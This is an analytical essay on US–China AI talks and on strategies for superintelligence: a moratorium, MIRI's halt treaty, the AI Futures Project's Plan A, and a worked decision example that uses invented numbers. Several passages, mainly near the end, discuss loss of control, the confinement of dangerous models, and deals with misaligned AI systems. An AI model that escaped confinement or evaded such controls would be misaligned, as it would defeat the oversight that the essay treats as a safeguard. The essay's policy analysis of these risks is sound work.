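After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The different names suggest that the two sides may not yet agree on what the talks are for.

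An incident channel could prevent a disastrous misunderstanding after an intrusion like the one in July, though it does not slow AI development. Scher and colleagues list hotlines between the two governments among the first steps towards their treaty, well before any limit on training.

Neither government has publicly come close to supporting such a limit. The day after the dialogue was announced, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. China has promoted international cooperation on AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but it puts much of the emphasis on sharing the technology widely. Its companies are also racing. The head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues.

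Britain has reportedly made a proposal through the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries. Other states would have to join any lasting agreement, so a wider forum has some value. However, the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors. It could endorse common rules for reporting incidents, for example, but another body would have to verify compliance with anything stricter.

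American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, may be the most difficult subject. They help the United States keep its lead, and in Gan's model they also lengthen the warning time a little. If they halved the growth of the follower's research capacity, the follower would need 13.3 months to catch up instead of 12. Halving the rate at which it copies the leader's methods would delay it more, to 14.9 months.

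China would probably want the controls lifted in return for accepting inspections. The draft treaty offers roughly that, since members could normally buy chips from each other. But if China ended up with as much computing power as the United States while still six months behind, the warning time at the start of a pause would fall to 4.4 months, and deterring cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Lifting the controls, the concession most likely to bring China into an agreement, would therefore make the agreement harder to enforce unless negotiators first found a much cheaper way to monitor chips or agreed to limit how many each side could have.

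## How the best choice depends on the facts

A government has to decide whether it wants an enforceable agreement with China, if it can get one, and which other strategy to choose if it cannot. Both decisions depend on things nobody knows yet, such as how hard alignment is and how soon superintelligence could arrive. Several researchers have tried to work out which strategy suits which circumstances.

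### Three comparisons and their assumptions

One published comparison covers three strategies. Under cooperative development, governments regulate AI companies and help the careful ones build defences, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous AI spreads. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI industry and races to build aligned AI first. Under a global moratorium, states jointly stop developing AI above some level of capability until they know how to continue safely.

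The analysts ranked the strategies according to how hard alignment is and how long it will be until AI can do any scientific or economic work that a person could do remotely.

| Time left | Easy: today's methods are enough | Moderate: experimental methods are enough | Hard: needs fundamentally new methods, or is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
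| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with stronger oversight | Moratorium, especially if under 10 years |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

A moratorium makes more sense if alignment is hard, because it doesn't matter who wins the race to build powerful AI if nobody can control it. If powerful AI is more than 20 years away, researchers might find a safer approach without a moratorium.

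The ranking starts with no preference among the three strategies and assumes that governments could carry out any of them. But the analysts consider a moratorium the least feasible, and warn that a failed one could be worse than none if it slowed only the most careful developers. Anyone who shares that doubt would have reason to choose a moratorium less often than the table suggests. The analysts lean toward cooperative development, which they recommend as the default in uncertain cases because governments can switch from it later.

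The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the treaty that would halt development, compares four paths in its *Summary*: a global halt, a US national project to build superintelligence first, light regulation, and mutual threats of sabotage. MIRI judges each by its risk of loss of control, misuse, war and lasting authoritarian rule. It finds that a national project has an extremely high risk of loss of control, that light regulation lets dangerous models spread, and that sabotage could start a war. It concludes that only a halt is sufficient.

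MIRI assumes that the current path probably leads to human extinction. With that assumption, a halt is almost certain to look best, since two of the other paths continue development and the third may not stop it. Someone who put the risk at 2 percent could accept much of what MIRI says about each path and still choose light regulation. The four harms also don't include the benefits people would miss under a halt. And the harms differ greatly in scale, because humanity could recover from most wars but not from extinction.

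In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues trace disagreements over AI strategy to beliefs about what superintelligence would do. Followers of the dominance doctrine expect that the first country to build it will keep control of it and gain overwhelming military superiority. Followers of the extinction doctrine agree that it would be that powerful but expect that nobody will keep control of it. Followers of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many jobs while leaving states and economies recognisable.

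A government's strategy follows fairly directly from its doctrine. If it believes in dominance, it has reason to race or to sabotage its rivals. If it expects extinction, it should want a long delay or a ban, and if it expects replacement, it may consider ordinary regulation enough. Amadori and colleagues warn that governments with different doctrines could come into conflict, because one may take extreme measures that another considers an unprovoked attack.

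The paper's categories may reflect the fact that co-author Miotti's organisation campaigns for a prohibition. Amadori and colleagues group Yann LeCun, who doubts that today's methods will lead to human-level AI, with Altman and Amodei, who expect dramatic progress within a few years. This leaves no separate category for the main alternative to the two most alarming doctrines, the view that developers can control superintelligence and share its benefits widely. However, Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts fit more than one category.

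### Pausing, negotiating and resuming

The AI Futures Project combines several strategies in sequence, first pausing, then seeking a deal with China, and resuming slowly only if the talks fail. Lifland wants the pause to come first partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed, he would also try to slow China down.

This order works only if the talks finish before China catches up. If China needs six months to catch up, four months of talks would leave a lead of two months. China could also stall while its companies caught up. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, argues that the lead would last longer than this because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

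AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the agreement the project would most like to see, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the plan has these stages:

| Years | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to pause work on new models, while existing ones keep running |
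| 2030–2035 | Developers gradually raise capability to the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | Capability stays there while researchers work on alignment |
| From 2040 | Once they have established that it is safe, developers go on to superintelligence |

During the second pause, AI systems would do much of the alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but that a billion human-level AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast could plausibly finish in a few years. These AIs would have to be aligned and honest, so people would need to solve an easier version of the alignment problem before getting help with the harder one. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

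Plan A also requires companies to publish their research methods but not their models' weights, so that others can catch up and check each other's work. The project's alternative, Plan S, would stop capability from rising at all. *A short summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial digest, quotes the project's view that Plan S is better if the agreement is stable and stronger models would add little to safety. The project prefers Plan A because it expects that a complete stop would collapse within about a decade.

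Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent, and he thinks there would be about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it did. That makes the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe only about 4 to 17 percent. The scenario assumes that the US government acts in the best interests of its own country and the world. That assumption is reasonable for testing whether a plan could work, but it is not evidence of whether anyone will try it.

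*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, points out that AI could do little to help enforce the agreement at first and more later. This is a problem because the parties would trust each other least at the start. Scher worries that verification would instead get harder over time, because secret projects become harder to detect once AI replaces the researchers who might have reported them. Both effects seem likely, and nobody knows which would be stronger.

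Larsen (2026) notes in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through the rival proposals in as much detail as Plan A. It may therefore look worse than vaguer plans simply because its difficulties are easier to see.

### A choice with invented numbers

Suppose a government has three options. It can let developers proceed under confinement, delay superintelligence for five years, or ban it permanently. The government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that alignment is easy, a 40 percent chance that it is moderate and a 30 percent chance that it is hard. These and the following numbers are invented:

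| Risk of existential catastrophe | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers proceed now under confinement | 2% | 20% | 80% | 32.6% |
| They launch after a five-year delay that holds | 1% | 8% | 60% | 21.5% |
| A delay or ban collapses into a race | 5% | 35% | 90% | 42.5% |

The government gives a good future with superintelligence 100 points and a catastrophe 0. Life without superintelligence gets 60, so the government would accept up to a 40 percent risk of catastrophe to avoid going without it forever. The five-year delay subtracts 3 points, mainly because about 3.5 percent of people die in that time. The delay has a 20 percent chance of collapsing into a race, and the ban has a 40 percent chance because it has to last much longer.

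If alignment is moderately hard, for example, the delay scores 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 65 − 3 = 83.6. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Option | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed under confinement | 98.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 67.4 |
| Five-year delay | 95.2 | 83.6 | 31.0 | 71.3 |
| Permanent ban | 74.0 | 62.0 | 40.0 | 59.0 |

Each option is best in one of the three cases, and the delay is best on average. Its advantage is small enough that any one of several changes would reverse it. In the next table, when the chance of one level of difficulty changes, the chances of the other two stay in the same ratio.

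| Input | Starting value | The ranking changes if it is above | New best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is easy | 30% | 71% | Proceed |
| Chance that the delay collapses | 20% | 39% | Proceed |
| Average risk after a delay that holds | 21.5% | 26% | Proceed |
| Cost of the delay | 3 points | 7 points | Proceed |
| Chance that alignment is hard | 30% | 70% | Ban |
| Value of life without superintelligence | 60 points | 80 points | Ban |

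The choice between proceeding and delaying therefore depends mostly on research and politics. A delay is worthwhile only if states can keep to it and safety researchers use it well. If a delay lowered the average risk from 32.6 to only 27 percent, the government should proceed immediately, even though waiting would make superintelligence safer.

The choice between a delay and a ban depends more on values. Someone who gives life without superintelligence a score of 80 would refuse any risk above 20 percent to get superintelligence. Under Jones's more cautious assumptions, in which no amount of extra consumption justifies a risk above one in seven, the ban would be the best choice. Someone who hoped to live for 1,400 years would give life without superintelligence a far lower score and rank the ban last. Better enforcement would not make the ban the best choice at the starting values, because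 even a ban that never failed would score only 60.

Better confinement makes proceeding safer, but it also makes a later launch safer, which limits how much it strengthens the case for proceeding. If it reduced every risk in the first table by the same proportion, proceeding would become the best option only at a reduction of about 57 percent.

### Which choices people can undo

In this example, developers launch after five years even if they have learned that alignment is hard. Suppose governments could instead turn the delay into a ban in that case, and that this worked as well as a ban from the start. The delay would then score 40 instead of 31 when alignment was hard, and its average would rise from 71.3 to 74. This gain is the value of keeping the choice open, and it disappears if researchers learn nothing or if companies force the delay to end on schedule.

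People who prioritise reversible choices argue that everyone will know more later, so nobody should take irreversible steps now. This is a good argument against publishing a dangerous model's weights, since a developer can publish them next year but can never recall them. It also seems to favour a delay, which governments can end whenever they like.

But ending a delay does not bring back the people who died during it or restore the lead a country gave up. How much a lost lead matters depends on which doctrine is true. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others forever, losing the lead to a hostile state might be as irreversible as publishing the weights. Under the replacement doctrine, the country would lose some sales and influence. Under the extinction doctrine, it would lose nothing of value, because nobody could control what the winner built.

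A regulator that licenses every frontier model can also become hard to remove, because its staff and the companies it has already approved have a reason to keep it. Scher and colleagues would introduce their agreement in stages, which would at least let governments reconsider before the strictest controls began. MIRI thinks the danger of lasting authoritarian rule is fairly low if many countries build the controls together, but higher if a halt follows a national project that has already put one country in charge.

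Waiting can also close off options. MIRI expects controlling AI through chips to become less promising if the chip supply chain expands, so cooperative development is a flexible default only while governments can still tighten it. Like Carlsmith, MIRI recommends first building the ability to stop AI development, which it calls an "off switch". Building one seems a better first step than a ban or waiting, though Carlsmith's worry about who would control it still applies.

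Plan A tries to make progress reversible. Kokotajlo expects that if the agreement failed, countries might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when it began, and would race much faster. In the scenario, China therefore puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the other country could easily seize them. If the agreement failed, each would destroy its new chips rather than lose them.

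The plan to destroy data centres if the agreement fails is ingenious, but it would undo only the growth in hardware. By then, companies would have published years of research, and dozens of them would have copies of expert-level models. Governments would also have to decide during a crisis whether to destroy data centres on which much of their economies depended. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that Larsen considers the data-centre expansion a good idea only if this destruction is reliable, verification works, and raising capability quickly has large benefits. If either government might hesitate to destroy its data centres, the expansion makes a failed agreement more dangerous.

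### How the strategies depend on each other

Researchers who study dangerous AI models still need confinement during a pause in training, because the pause does not make existing models safe to study. Bostrom's advice to build AGI quickly and then wait relies on confinement even more.

Confinement would be very difficult during Plan A's second pause. ITmedia reports that AI does about 85 percent of the work in the scenario by 2035, and systems that run factories and offices can't stay in a sandbox. If operating them carried a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each month, the risk over five years would be about 11 percent. The project's defences also include deals with misaligned AI systems, but *Plan A by AI 2040* calls this overconfident, since nobody knows whether such systems would honour them.

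This high ceiling also means that people give up much less during the delay than they would if capability stayed at today's level. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". A lower ceiling would be safer, but people would give up more by waiting, and that loss is one of the inputs that can reverse the ranking in the worked example.

Staged release, as in Glasswing, works only while rivals stay behind. Suppose an open-weight equivalent appears 5.5 months after a new model is ready. If the developer spends two of those months on extra safety tests before giving defenders access, the defenders' head start shrinks to 3.5 months. But if every developer works at half speed, the open-weight equivalent takes 11 months to appear, and defenders get a nine-month head start after the same tests. A company that delays alone can therefore leave defenders worse off, whereas a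 joint slowdown helps them.

A joint slowdown depends on keeping weights private. The AI Futures Project opposes publishing frontier weights partly because a secret project could start from them. In its default forecast, AI goes from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in two months, so inspectors who took six months to find a hidden data centre would be too late.

Because the strategies depend on each other, a single failure can defeat several of them. If a rival steals a frontier model, the developer's sandbox no longer confines every copy, and its list of approved users no longer controls access. The developer may also lose the lead that allowed it to slow down. Protecting weights from theft is therefore worthwhile whether a government prefers confinement, staged release or delay, and the government can start before settling how hard alignment is.
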